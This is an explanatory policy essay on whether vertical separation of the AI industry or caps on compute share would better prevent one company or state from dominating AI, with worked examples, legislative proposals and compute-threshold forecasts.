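# Vertical separation and compute share caps as ways to prevent concentration of AI power

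## What are the two tools, and what are they meant to prevent?

Vertical separation and compute share caps are two proposals for preventing a single company or state from controlling advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Vertical separation would bar a company from owning several stages of the chain that produces AI, for instance both the data centres and the models that run in them. A compute share cap would limit how much of the world's AI computing power any one actor may hold or use. Both respond to the fact that a handful of companies supply the chips, the data centres and the most capable models, and at least one of them supplies all three. Separation comes from competition law, while the cap comes from work on AI safety and security.

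### The AI stack

People in the industry call the chain that produces AI the "stack". *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) divides it into four layers.

The bottom layer is hardware, above all the specialised chips that do the calculating. Nvidia has between 80 and 95 percent of the market for the graphics chips that AI uses. It designs the chips, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes them. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and they cost up to $200 million each. The next layer is the cloud, which consists of large data centres whose owners rent out computing power. Microsoft, Amazon and Google dominate that market. In the model layer above it, companies such as OpenAI gather data and train general-purpose models on it. The top layer is applications, such as ChatGPT. When Narechania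 and Sitaraman wrote, a question typed into ChatGPT went to OpenAI's GPT-4, which ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, which ran on chips designed by Nvidia and made by TSMC.

Several companies helped produce that answer, but Google can produce one with far less outside help. It designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, owns the data centres that hold them, trains the Gemini models and builds AI features into its search engine. Amazon also designs AI chips on a large scale, and Microsoft and Meta do so on a smaller one, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Companies like these, with very large fleets of data centres, are called hyperscalers and are the obvious targets of a separation rule.

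### How to count computing power

"Compute" is short for the computing power that developers use to build and run AI models. People measure it in two ways that are easy to confuse. One is the amount of work done, counted in single arithmetic operations, or FLOP. The other is capacity, the speed at which a stock of chips can do that work. A US executive order of October 2023, since rescinded, used both. It required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and any computing cluster able to perform more than 10^20 operations per second. A cluster with exactly that capacity, running at full speed, would reach the reporting threshold for models in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days.

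Capacity is hard to add up, because chips differ in speed. The method in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a set of public estimates, is to translate everything into one common chip, the Nvidia H100:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (rated speed of the chip ÷ rated speed of an H100)

Google's TPUv7 is rated at about 2.3 times the speed of an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion uses the manufacturers' figures for one type of low-precision arithmetic, and a chip's usefulness depends on the job. The unit is rough but workable for comparing companies.

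Developers use training compute to produce a model and inference compute to run the finished model for users. One training run takes vastly more computation than answering one question, but popular models answer a great many questions. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training and about half for inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

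### The difference in a four-firm industry

Vertical separation is a rule that stops one company from owning or controlling more than one layer of the stack. Versions differ in where they draw the line (between chips and cloud, say, or between cloud and models) and in how strict they are. Khan (2019), in *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce*, distinguishes full bans, which keep a company out of a line of business, from milder rules that let it stay in if it runs that business through a separate affiliate. A share cap limits every actor to a maximum fraction of some stated total, such as all the AI compute in the world, regardless of which layers the actor owns.

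Suppose four firms own all AI compute, and the largest, Aster, also designs the chips that everyone uses. A government could impose vertical separation on these firms. Alternatively, it could let them keep operating in more than one layer of the industry but cap each firm at 30 percent of all compute.

| Firm | At the start | After separation | After a 30% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aster | Designs chips, owns 50% of compute, trains models | Three companies: a chip designer, a cloud with 50% of compute, a model developer | Designs chips, owns 30%, trains models |
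| Birch | Owns 25%, trains models | Two companies: a cloud with 25%, a model developer | Owns 30%, trains models |
| Cedar | Owns 15%, rents it out | No change | Owns 25%, rents it out |
| Dune | Owns 10%, trains models | Two companies: a cloud with 10%, a model developer | Owns 15%, trains models |

Separation removes a cloud company's motive to favor its own model developer. Aster's old cloud business no longer has a sister company training models, so it gains nothing by giving Dune's developers slow service or a bad price. But it still owns half the world's compute, and the rule doesn't stop a single model developer from renting all of it, along with Birch's quarter.

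The cap, by contrast, reduces Aster's share of compute but leaves the company vertically integrated. Aster must give up 20 percentage points, and no firm ends up with more than 30 percent. But Aster still designs the chips Dune needs, competes with Dune in models, and can put Dune's order at the back of the queue. Three firms can hold at most 90 percent under the cap, so using all the compute requires at least four. The cap also works only if those firms are independent in practice, since Aster and Birch acting together would control 60 percent.

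The effect of a cap depends on whether it counts the compute a firm owns or the compute it uses. Five hyperscalers owned 71 percent of the compute that Epoch AI could track at the end of 2025. OpenAI probably had the most compute available to it of any frontier developer at that time, with about 1.7 million H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's median estimate, narrowly ahead of Google DeepMind. It rented nearly all of that compute, so a cap on ownership alone would hardly have affected it.

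### Market power and a decisive lead

Aster could do two different kinds of harm. It could overcharge its customers and shut out its rivals, which economists call market power. Or it could gain a decisive lead by building AI so far ahead of everyone else's that nobody, including governments, could resist what Aster chose to do.

The familiar danger is market power. Monopolists tend to charge more for worse products, buy potential competitors, and make it hard for customers to leave. In *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, Sitaraman describes the worry particular to AI that a cloud company with its own models could favour them over those of competitors who rent its machines. Sitaraman also counts the political influence such a company may gain among the dangers. But the company is still subject to a government, and a court can fine it or break it up.

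The idea of a decisive lead goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* defined a "decisive strategic advantage" as a level of technological and other advantages that would let its holder achieve "complete world domination". That bar is very high, and it changes over time. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry in an online wiki on the subject, gives the example of technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today.

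The definition sets a high bar, as became clear when readers applied it to the atomic bomb in *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter. For a few years after 1945, only the United States had the bomb, the most destructive weapon yet built. One reader thought the country could have dominated the world by using it without scruple. Another doubted this, because the Soviet Union had recovered after losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so the loss of a few cities probably wouldn't have defeated it. KatjaGrace added that even if the United States as a whole could have dominated the world, a small group within the country would have found it hard.

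In the same discussion, AI researcher Paul Christiano wrote that a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources could end up with 90 percent if something it owned, such as the capacity to do AI research, suddenly became far more valuable than anyone had expected. That is a reason to watch a company's share of compute as well as its share of sales. Christiano thought this scenario was not too likely, and that others would be more likely to seize a dominant company's assets by force than the company would be to get away with plundering the world.

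The debate has since moved to states and remains unsettled. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) separates two levels of advantage. A state might use AI to build weapons that subdue its rivals but leave their nuclear deterrent intact, or it might gain a "strategic monopoly" that cancels the deterrent too. Only the second is plainly a decisive lead in Bostrom's sense. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more sceptical that anyone will gain such a lead. Very advanced AI might well overwhelm an opponent who has only today's systems, but the opponent will more probably have systems slightly behind the leader's. Military strength may also depend mostly on who has more drones and other weapons, and a rival that saw itself falling badly behind might turn to sabotage or missile strikes before the gap became permanent.

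Market power and a decisive lead can each exist without the other. ASML has market power because it is the sole supplier of a machine that the whole industry needs, yet it trains no frontier models. A secret government laboratory could in principle reach a decisive lead without selling anything. The two harms also differ in whether they can be corrected later. If a regulator is slow to notice an abuse of market power, customers overpay for some years and then a court stops it. A rule against a decisive lead has to work beforehand, because the holder of such a lead can by definition ignore the court.

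### Where each tool comes from

The United States has long used vertical separation. Khan recounts that by 1900, six firms owned 90 percent of the country's anthracite coal, and railroads controlled both the coal and the tracks. The railroads would not give independent mining companies enough wagons to get their coal to market. Congress responded in 1906 with the "commodities clause", which forbade railroads to carry goods other than timber that they had produced or had an interest in. It applied a similar rule to banks in the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956, which prohibited the banking groups it covered from acquiring businesses outside banking and gave them two years to sell those they had.

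Khan, a legal scholar who later chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, set out to revive this tradition for Amazon, Google, Facebook and Apple. Narechania and Sitaraman then carried it over to AI, with the cloud in the place of the railroad: a utility that should sell computing capacity to all comers and not compete with its own customers. (The bills and reports that would put such a rule into law are a more recent matter.)

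The share cap grows out of compute governance, which means steering AI through the chips it runs on. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) points out that the amount of compute behind leading AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years. Whoever controls the chips therefore has influence over frontier AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for compute governance, naming four properties that make compute easier to govern than the other inputs to AI, which are data, algorithms and talent.

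Compute is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and sits in an industrial building that is difficult to hide, though finding the building doesn't reveal what the chips are computing. Compute is also excludable, because whoever possesses a chip can keep others off it, and two users cannot use the same capacity at once. By contrast, anyone can copy a published algorithm, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict an encryption method in the 1970s. Compute is quantifiable too, since an inspector can count chips and look up their speeds, whereas nobody has a good measure of how talented a research team is. Finally, the supply chain is concentrated. ASML, TSMC and Nvidia each dominate a step of it, so a government that wants to know where the chips go has only a few companies to ask.

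A share cap needs all of these properties, but it is a later extension of this work. The "compute caps" that Sastry and colleagues describe are physical limits on how many chips can be networked together. They would limit the size of a single training run, but not how many chips a company could own. There are fewer proposals to cap an actor's total holdings.

Neither tradition was mainly meant to prevent a decisive lead in AI. Compute governance grew out of concerns about dangerous models, misuse and export controls, and its proponents warn that it could itself concentrate power, because somebody has to decide who gets the chips. The antimonopoly tradition comes closer than its reputation suggests. Khan finds six purposes behind past separations, and one is preventing excessive concentrations of power, alongside such aims as removing conflicts of interest and keeping essential services stable.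 But the fear was that bankers might steer both credit and industry and bend politicians to their wishes, a serious threat but a much smaller one than world domination.

This makes the tools hard to compare. The traditional test of separation is whether small developers get fair prices and new firms enter the market, while the natural test of a cap is whether anyone's share exceeds the limit. Aster's industry could pass either test and fail the other. Even passing both would not prove that a decisive lead was out of reach, because a developer with 30 percent of the world's compute and much better algorithms than anyone else's might still gain one.

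## How would vertical separation of the AI industry work?

Laws to separate the layers of the AI industry could range from requiring companies to keep separate accounts for each layer to forbidding cloud companies from training models. Amazon is an example of a company that works in every layer. It designs Trainium AI chips, rents out computing power through Amazon Web Services (AWS), trains its own Nova models, and owns part of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

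### From separate accounts to a ban on entry

The mildest rule would make Amazon keep separate accounts for AWS and for Nova, showing what one pays the other. A regulator could then see that Nova pays less for chips than outside customers do, but the rule wouldn't stop Amazon from giving Nova that subsidy. The three biggest cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet, already publish their cloud revenue separately (Ramzanali, 2025, *How to Regulate the Cloud*), but those figures don't reveal internal prices.

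A stricter rule would put Nova in a separate subsidiary, with its own managers, and make it deal with AWS as an unrelated company would. This would forbid informal favours between colleagues but do little about the reason for them, since the profits of both businesses would still go to the same shareholders. The heads of AWS and Google Cloud are already called chief executives, and Ramzanali describes the big clouds as fairly autonomous.

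A "spin-off" may leave the parent company in control. In *Why Shouldn't Amazon Spinoff AWS And Annapurna Labs?*, Morgan (2026) suggests selling stakes of 20 or 30 percent in AWS and in Annapurna Labs, the unit that designs Amazon's chips. Investors could then buy into the cloud business directly, but Amazon would keep a majority and still choose who runs it.

A ban on favouring one's own models goes further. Amazon could own both AWS and Nova, but AWS would have to offer Nova's competitors the same access, price and quality of service as Nova. In theory this removes the harm completely, but it is hard to check whether a company obeys. Narechania and Sitaraman call such rules a second-best strategy, because officials must audit particular business practices or wait for complaints from firms that are afraid to report the platform they depend on. Favouritism can be hard to see from outside.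 Ramzanali cites a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigation which found that one hyperscaler had pushed a startup down the queue for scarce chips to serve a large AI partner.

Forced divestiture would require Amazon to sell either AWS or its AI business. AWS would then have no motive to favour Amazon's AI business, and inspectors would only have to check who owns what. But the order would bind only the company that receives it, and would cover only what that company owns at the time. Unless the order also restricted future activities, AWS could hire researchers and start developing a new model immediately after the sale.

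A ban on entering another layer closes that gap. It applies to the whole industry, including companies that don't exist yet. No cloud company may develop a model or buy a model developer, and any company already in both businesses has to give one up. Most proposals for AI combine such a ban with an initial divestiture and some duty of equal treatment.

### Where the proposals draw the line

Narechania and Sitaraman see the cloud as a utility and would separate it from every layer above it. They would let chips and cloud stay under one owner if regulators decide that the two work better together. Google could then keep its TPU chips and data centres but would have to give up its Gemini models.

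Ramzanali, who works on AI policy at Vanderbilt University, turned this idea into a sample bill. It would separate two kinds of cloud service from AI models, AI applications and finished software delivered over the internet, such as Microsoft 365. The two services are renting out raw computing power (infrastructure as a service) and renting out tools for building software on it (platform as a service), which he thinks cannot feasibly be separated from each other today. Cloud providers of any size would have twelve months to comply. Nobody could work for both sides at once, even as a contractor.

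Which stakes companies would have to sell depends on the bill's definitions. The bill defines "control" of a company as holding at least 25 percent of its shares, profits or board seats. When Ramzanali wrote, Microsoft had invested nearly $14 billion in OpenAI for a claim to 49 percent of its future profits up to a cap, which would easily have counted as control. Alphabet's 14 percent stake in Anthropic would not have. But the bill also forbids a "beneficial interest", meaning access to competitively sensitive information or the ability to affect a company's strategic decisions. The FTC had found that the partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers had such features, so Alphabet might have had to sell anyway.

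The ban applies to cloud providers and their owners. It covers any line of business that uses an AI model, except where the model only improves the provider's own operations. Read literally, it would stop Amazon from owning both AWS and an online shop with an AI assistant, so in practice AWS would become a standalone company.

The bill has one large exemption, for private clouds, meaning computing that a company runs for its own use. Ramzanali argues that companies of all sizes still have computers on their own premises, and that these don't distort markets in a way that calls for a policy. He accepts that Meta, which builds data centres for its own AI, would stay integrated. The exemption is sensible if the goal is to limit market power, since Meta has no cloud customers to mistreat, but much less so if the goal is to stop a company from gaining a decisive lead. A company could own the largest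 computing cluster in the world and train models on it, as long as it never rented any of it out.

*Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market*, by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, lists several options: keeping cloud companies out of general-purpose models, making Big Tech sell its cloud businesses, keeping model developers out of related markets, and stopping chip designers from investing in AI developers. The restriction on chip designers is unusual because it starts from the bottom layer, but as worded it might not affect Nvidia's investments in CoreWeave and Nebius, since both are cloud companies.

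The newest and most ambitious proposal is a framework for a National AI Charter Act, released on 1 October 2026 by Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic member of Congress from Seattle. Every AI company would need a federal charter to do business in the United States, on terms partly copied from national bank charters, according to her office's *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026). Congress would have to approve charters for companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new federal authority would decide on smaller companies. Charters would come up for reapproval every ten years.

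As a condition of the charter, a company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). This separation rule is meant to keep chip and cloud companies from controlling the models that depend on them. Chartered companies also couldn't take part in search or social media, or own businesses in sectors such as retail and banking. The framework would prohibit shared board members, cross-equity stakes and exclusive bundling deals. The ban on cross-equity stakes would presumably make Alphabet's 14 percent stake in Anthropic unlawful, whether or not it counts as control. Google would have to separate Gemini from both its search engine and its cloud business.

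At an event in Washington on 1 December 2026, Jayapal said in answer to a question that AWS would have to choose between its cloud infrastructure and its AI systems under her proposal, and divest one of them (Saxena, 2026, *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*). Amazon, the largest employer among the companies in the debate, has its headquarters in her district.

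Jayapal has not introduced the framework as a bill. It doesn't define "AI company" or explain how the restrictions would apply to particular corporate structures. Under a plain reading of "infrastructure or systems, but not both", Meta would have to choose between the two even though it doesn't rent out its AI data centres. A future bill might make that requirement explicit, or might copy Ramzanali's exemption.

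In The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), she bases her case for the charter on surveillance, children's safety, workers and concentrated markets, with little reference to a race for dominance. Separation is meant to "break Big Tech's grip on AI" and let other models emerge. The framework would address catastrophic risks separately, by banning models that could escape human control or help to build weapons of mass destruction, whoever owned the data centre.

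### The industry's reply

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, made the general case against separation in March 2025, well before Jayapal's framework. Its *Intense Competition Across the AI Stack* (2025) argues that every layer is already competitive, partly because of vertical integration. Google, Amazon and Microsoft began designing AI chips to avoid depending on a single supplier. If the law had kept cloud companies out of chips, Nvidia would have had fewer challengers. CCIA warns that blanket prohibitions on vertical integration could stop this kind of progress, and it prefers that regulators address abuses case by case.

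The point about chips is strong, and the main proposals are largely consistent with it. Ramzanali's bill doesn't stop a cloud company from designing chips, Narechania and Sitaraman would allow one company to do both, and Jayapal's framework appears to class both as "infrastructure". All three put the main separation between models and the layer directly below them.

CCIA is less persuasive about the models themselves. It counts 94 companies that have developed more than 250 foundation models since 2018, over half of them under open licences. But the count doesn't show how many models are near the frontier, and many small developers could coexist with one that is far ahead. CCIA also points to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that trained a strong model on relatively few high-end chips. If efficiency can make up for hardware, then hardware ownership and rules about it matter less.

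CCIA adds that startups can choose among several clouds and move if they are unhappy. Ramzanali describes moving as harder, because the customer may have to pay fees to take its data out, rewrite software and retrain staff. In August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 was available as a built-in service only on Microsoft's cloud, and Gemini only on Google's. Ramzanali grants that customers can run virtually any model elsewhere with more effort.

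Ramzanali argues that a forced sale needn't hurt shareholders, who would swap one asset for another, and that an independent AWS might win customers who now hesitate to buy from a competitor. That may be right, but Amazon could already get those gains by splitting itself up voluntarily. It hasn't, which suggests that its managers think the pieces are worth more together.

### What would happen to seven companies

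A strict version of the rule, going further than any of the main proposals, would let a company hold only one of chip design, data centres or models. The table applies this version to seven companies and assumes that those that own data centres keep them. If Google instead kept Gemini and sold its data centres, the last column would change little except for the new owner's name.

| Company | Layers it holds now | What it would have to sell | Who would control the compute afterwards |
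|---|---|---|---|
| Google | TPU chips, data centres, Gemini models | Chip design, Gemini, its stake in Anthropic | Google would own it; Gemini's new owner would probably be the largest tenant |
| Amazon | Trainium chips, data centres, Nova models | Annapurna Labs, Nova, its stake in Anthropic | Amazon would own it; Anthropic and others would rent it |
| Microsoft | Some chip design, data centres, models | Chip design, its models, its stake in OpenAI | Microsoft would own it; OpenAI and others would rent it |
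| Meta | Some chip design, data centres, models | Chip design and its models | Meta would own it; the new owner of its models would probably rent it |
| SpaceX | Data centres, Grok models | Grok | SpaceX would own it; Anthropic would go on renting Colossus 1 |
| OpenAI | Mainly models, with stakes in data-centre ventures | Those stakes | Its suppliers would own it; OpenAI would go on using it |
| Anthropic | Mainly models | Little or nothing | Its suppliers would own it; Anthropic would go on using it |

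Vertical separation would be a major change for Google. The people who train Gemini now get their chips from their own employer. After separation, they would have to get them through a contract, and other developers could bid for the same chips.

Vertical separation would change very little for OpenAI and Anthropic. They would have different shareholders, and OpenAI would lose its interest in Stargate, a data-centre venture in which it invested alongside Oracle, but neither would have to give back any chips. Strict separation would make every developer rent its compute, which is how OpenAI came to have probably the most compute of any developer.

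### The Colossus 1 rental

SpaceX owns the Colossus data centres in Tennessee and also trains the Grok models, which compete with Anthropic's Claude. In 2026 it rented all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic. The deal is unexpected under the usual argument for separation, which is that an integrated owner will keep its computing power from rivals.

Suppose Congress now imposed the strict rule and SpaceX sold Grok. Anthropic's lease on Colossus 1 could continue. If anything, it would be more secure, because SpaceX would no longer have a competing model for which it might want the machines back. Anthropic would control what ran in Colossus 1 without owning any of it, so an official who looked only at ownership would conclude that the industry was fully separated.

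Separation would not limit how many more data centres the same developer could rent. It would also allow two model developers to merge, since both are in the same layer.

Ramzanali's bill might even make things worse in this case. Renting out Colossus 1 could make SpaceX a cloud provider and force it to choose between the rental business and Grok. This is arguable, because the bill borrows a federal definition of cloud computing that refers to on-demand access to "a shared pool" of resources, and a data centre let to one customer is not obviously shared. But if the definition did apply, SpaceX's easiest way to comply would be to end the lease and use the machines for Grok, since the bill exempts private clouds. An independent developer would then lose a data centre because of a rule meant to open up access to compute. Amazon, with more than $100 billion a year in cloud revenue, would hardly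 close AWS to outsiders for the sake of Nova, but a company with a single big tenant might end that tenant's lease to keep its own model.

### Whether an independent supplier would refuse

Defenders of separation can reasonably answer that a developer that rents its chips has less power than one that owns them. Google needs nobody's permission to devote every TPU it has to one training run. If another company owned the chips, it could refuse, ration them among its customers, or tell the government that one customer had suddenly asked for all of them. A court that wanted to stop a dangerous developer could send its order to the supplier, whose staff would own no shares in the developer and would have less reason to delay.

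Suppliers do get requests this large. Morgan reports that two hyperscalers each offered to take all of the 2026 capacity of Graviton, Amazon's general-purpose processor, and Amazon could not have accepted both offers.

It is less clear that a supplier would refuse for the right reason. A data-centre company needs revenue, and a rich customer that wants the whole building for years is close to ideal. In the rationing case that the FTC uncovered, the large AI developer got the chips while the startup waited. The hyperscaler in that case was favouring a partner, but an independent supplier might well do the same for its biggest customer. Some suppliers also have little power to refuse a large customer. Stargate's data centres are meant to serve OpenAI exclusively. CoreWeave has OpenAI as both an investor and a customer, and in May 2025 its market value was about a fortieth of a hyperscaler's.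 A separation rule could make OpenAI sell its shares in such companies, but they would need its business as much as before.

The proposals also weaken this answer. Narechania and Sitaraman want equal-access duties on top of separation because an independent cloud could still choose its users. That same freedom would let a supplier turn away a developer that had grown too powerful. Under Ramzanali's bill, a provider could not discriminate among "similarly situated users" in access, price or quality. A supplier might argue that a customer who wants half its chips is not in the same situation as one who wants a hundredth of them, but it would be taking a legal risk. The bill would also ban volume discounts, which would remove one advantage of being a very large tenant but would not limit a tenant's size.

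Reporting requirements have fared no better. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers, under executive orders that also called for reports on the training of large AI models. Ramzanali wants Congress to direct the department to finalize the identity checks but drop the reports, which critics had called hard to administer and unrelated to any proven risk. Cloud providers would then have no duty under these rules to report an American developer that rented enough compute for the largest training run in history.

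Congress could restore the reports. It could do so without vertical separation by requiring Google to report on its own training runs, though an outside supplier would have less reason to misreport them. A rule requiring suppliers to refuse computing power to a developer above some limit would be harder to write. Anthropic gets computing power from Amazon, Google and SpaceX, and each knows only how much it has supplied. If one refused to supply more, Anthropic might turn to the other two. Suppliers would therefore need to know the developer's total from all sources, and someone would have to set the limit.

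## How would a cap on compute work, and should it be a fixed number or a share?

A cap on a developer's total compute could be a fixed amount, such as two million H100-equivalents, or a share of the world's supply, such as 10 percent. These two caps would have been equal at the end of 2025, when chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). But the world's stock tripled in 2025, and two more years at that pace would bring it to 180 million. The 10 percent cap would then allow a developer 18 million H100-equivalents, while the fixed cap would still allow two million, or about 1 percent of the supply.

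Almost all published proposals cap compute at a fixed amount, and most limit something narrower than a developer's total compute. They usually aim to slow AI development or stop it before it reaches a dangerous level, rather than to prevent one company from controlling AI.

### What the proposals would limit

A compute cap can limit a single training run, a cluster of connected chips, one actor's total compute, or one actor's share of the world's compute.

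Limits on training runs are the most common kind of compute cap. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed an international body that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Governments would make cloud companies block everyone else's training runs above a suggested threshold of 10^24 FLOP. Miotti and Akash Wasil also drafted a treaty that would ban civilian and military systems above 10^24 FLOP. Developers of systems between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show that they were following safeguards, such as information security and outside audits.

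*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the same upper limit for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so nobody could legally train another model on that scale, but people could keep using the existing one. The ban might last for decades, until researchers know how to build superintelligent AI safely.

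A limit of 10^24 operations per training run would do little about the concentration of compute. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second, so the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could in theory reach the limit in about ten minutes. Real training runs fall well short of the rated speed, but OpenAI could still complete thousands of permitted runs a year, while a developer with a hundredth of its hardware could complete a hundredth as many. The limit would help somewhat by stopping OpenAI from training a larger model than anyone else. By itself, it wouldn't stop OpenAI from running far more experiments or copies of its models than other developers.

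Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposes a much higher limit in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*. No more than 10^27 FLOP could go into any AI model's output, and no model could run at more than 10^20 operations per second, roughly the speed of 100,000 H100s. Developers would have to report their compute use starting at 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 operations per second. When Aguirre wrote, no one had used 10^27 FLOP to train a model, so the cap would have allowed existing systems and blocked much larger ones.

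Limits on clusters work by restricting the connections between chips. Aguirre describes chips that carry a list of the other chips they may connect to, so that nobody can link more than a set number. This could be one way to enforce the "compute caps" of Sastry and colleagues. *The Closing Window* (2026) follows the plan by Scher and colleagues and proposes moving all clusters above a certain size into monitored data centres. That rule restricts where the chips are and what they do, but one company could still own most of them.

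Fixed limits on an actor's total compute are rarer. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) defines one version that caps the operations an actor may use in a given period and another that caps the combined speed of the hardware it may own. One example of the second is 5,000 trillion operations per second, or about five H100s, which is enough for a small laboratory but far below what any frontier developer needs. The study calculated how many past improvements in a catalogue of AI algorithms researchers could have developed under a given cap. It concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

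A cap could also limit the world's total compute. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would combine FLOP caps built into the chips with licences and caps on chip production. Production caps would slow all developers, but unless the government also decided who got the chips, they wouldn't change any developer's share, and the largest would stay the largest.

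### Amodei's speed limit, and percentages of a firm's own compute

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made the most prominent recent proposal for slowing AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he called for AI companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed five principles for legislation, including a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

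The "speed limit" on AI proposed by Anthropic CEO Amodei is a waiting period and sets no FLOP limit. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, the newsletter writer Parekh reports in *AI* (2026). In September, Amodei considered limiting how much compute companies could use for research on more capable models. He now prefers to block models that reach a given level of capability without matching safety and security, Parekh writes, because that rewards companies for making models safer.

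Neither version of the cap would restrict how much compute a company may acquire. Anthropic has been acquiring compute very fast and would be among the first companies affected by a share cap.

*How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes limits based on percentages of a company's own compute. A frontier company would have to spend at least 70 percent of its compute on serving outside customers and at least 25 percent on safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. A company with four million H100-equivalents could then use 200,000 for that purpose, and a company with one million could use 50,000. Both would slow down, but the larger one would still have four times as much compute for improving its models.

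### The missing proposal

No published proposal appears to specify a complete share cap, with a percentage, the total it applies to, a test of who counts as one actor, and a consequence for exceeding it. The closest is a sentence in *LLM Harms* (2025), which reports that antitrust scholars have argued for "compute quotas" to curb monopolies, modeled on limits on how much radio spectrum one telephone company may hold. It gives no percentage. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), a study of chips that can prove how their owners use them, discusses "balance of power guarantees", but those are for states.

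The table sorts the proposals by what they limit.

| What the rule limits | Proposal | Number | What the largest company could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training run | Hausenloy and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP for everyone except MAGIC | Carry out many smaller runs |
| One training run | Miotti and Wasil's treaty | Ban above 10^24 FLOP, safeguards from 10^21 | Carry out many smaller runs |
| One training run | Scher and colleagues | Ban above 10^24 FLOP, monitoring from 10^22 | Carry out many smaller runs |
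| One model | Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP in total, 10^20 operations per second | Develop and run many models |
| One cluster | *The Closing Window* | Large clusters only in monitored data centres | Own most of the clusters |
| One actor's hardware | *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* | Example of about five H100s | Improve its algorithms |
| World chip production | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Caps on production | Keep its share |
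| The uses of a company's own compute | AI Futures Project | At least 70% for customers, 25% for safety | Buy more compute |
| One actor's share of the total | Scholars cited in *LLM Harms* | None given | Depends on the percentage |

The bottom row has so little in it partly because most proposals for fixed limits come from people whose main fear is that humans will lose control of AI. In their view, four equally matched frontier developers are no safer than one, and may be more dangerous because they will race. Hausenloy and colleagues go furthest, proposing to put all frontier development in one institution, MAGIC. A 25 percent share cap that covered public bodies would make MAGIC illegal once it held more than a quarter of the world's compute.

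### How fixed thresholds age

The European Union's AI Act has the best-known fixed compute threshold now in force. It places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", including models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The Act does not ban models above this threshold, but the threshold's history is a good guide to what happens to any fixed number.

About 30 publicly available models had passed 10^25 FLOP by April 2025. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 will have passed it by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. Raising the threshold tenfold would only delay this growth. Two models were above 10^26 FLOP in April 2025, and the forecast for the end of 2028 is between 45 and 148. At both thresholds, each year is forecast to add more models than the year before.

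To get these figures, Kumar and Manning first projected the world's total compute used for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assumed that 40 percent of it would go to training publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in the two years after that. Then they divided the training compute among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. Their data come from a list of notable models that leaves out many lesser ones, so the count could well be higher. On the other hand, not every model will be sold in Europe, and the AI Act may not cover models that generate only images or video. The exact number is therefore uncertain, but a threshold that once covered only a few of the largest models will almost certainly cover many more.

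Better algorithms have the opposite effect, making a fixed threshold looser over time because developers can do more with less compute. Aguirre cites a study that found the compute needed for a given performance in image recognition fell 2.5-fold every year. If the same were true of frontier models, then after five years 10^25 FLOP would be enough to train a model that takes 10^27 FLOP today. Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP would then allow models far more capable than any it allows now.

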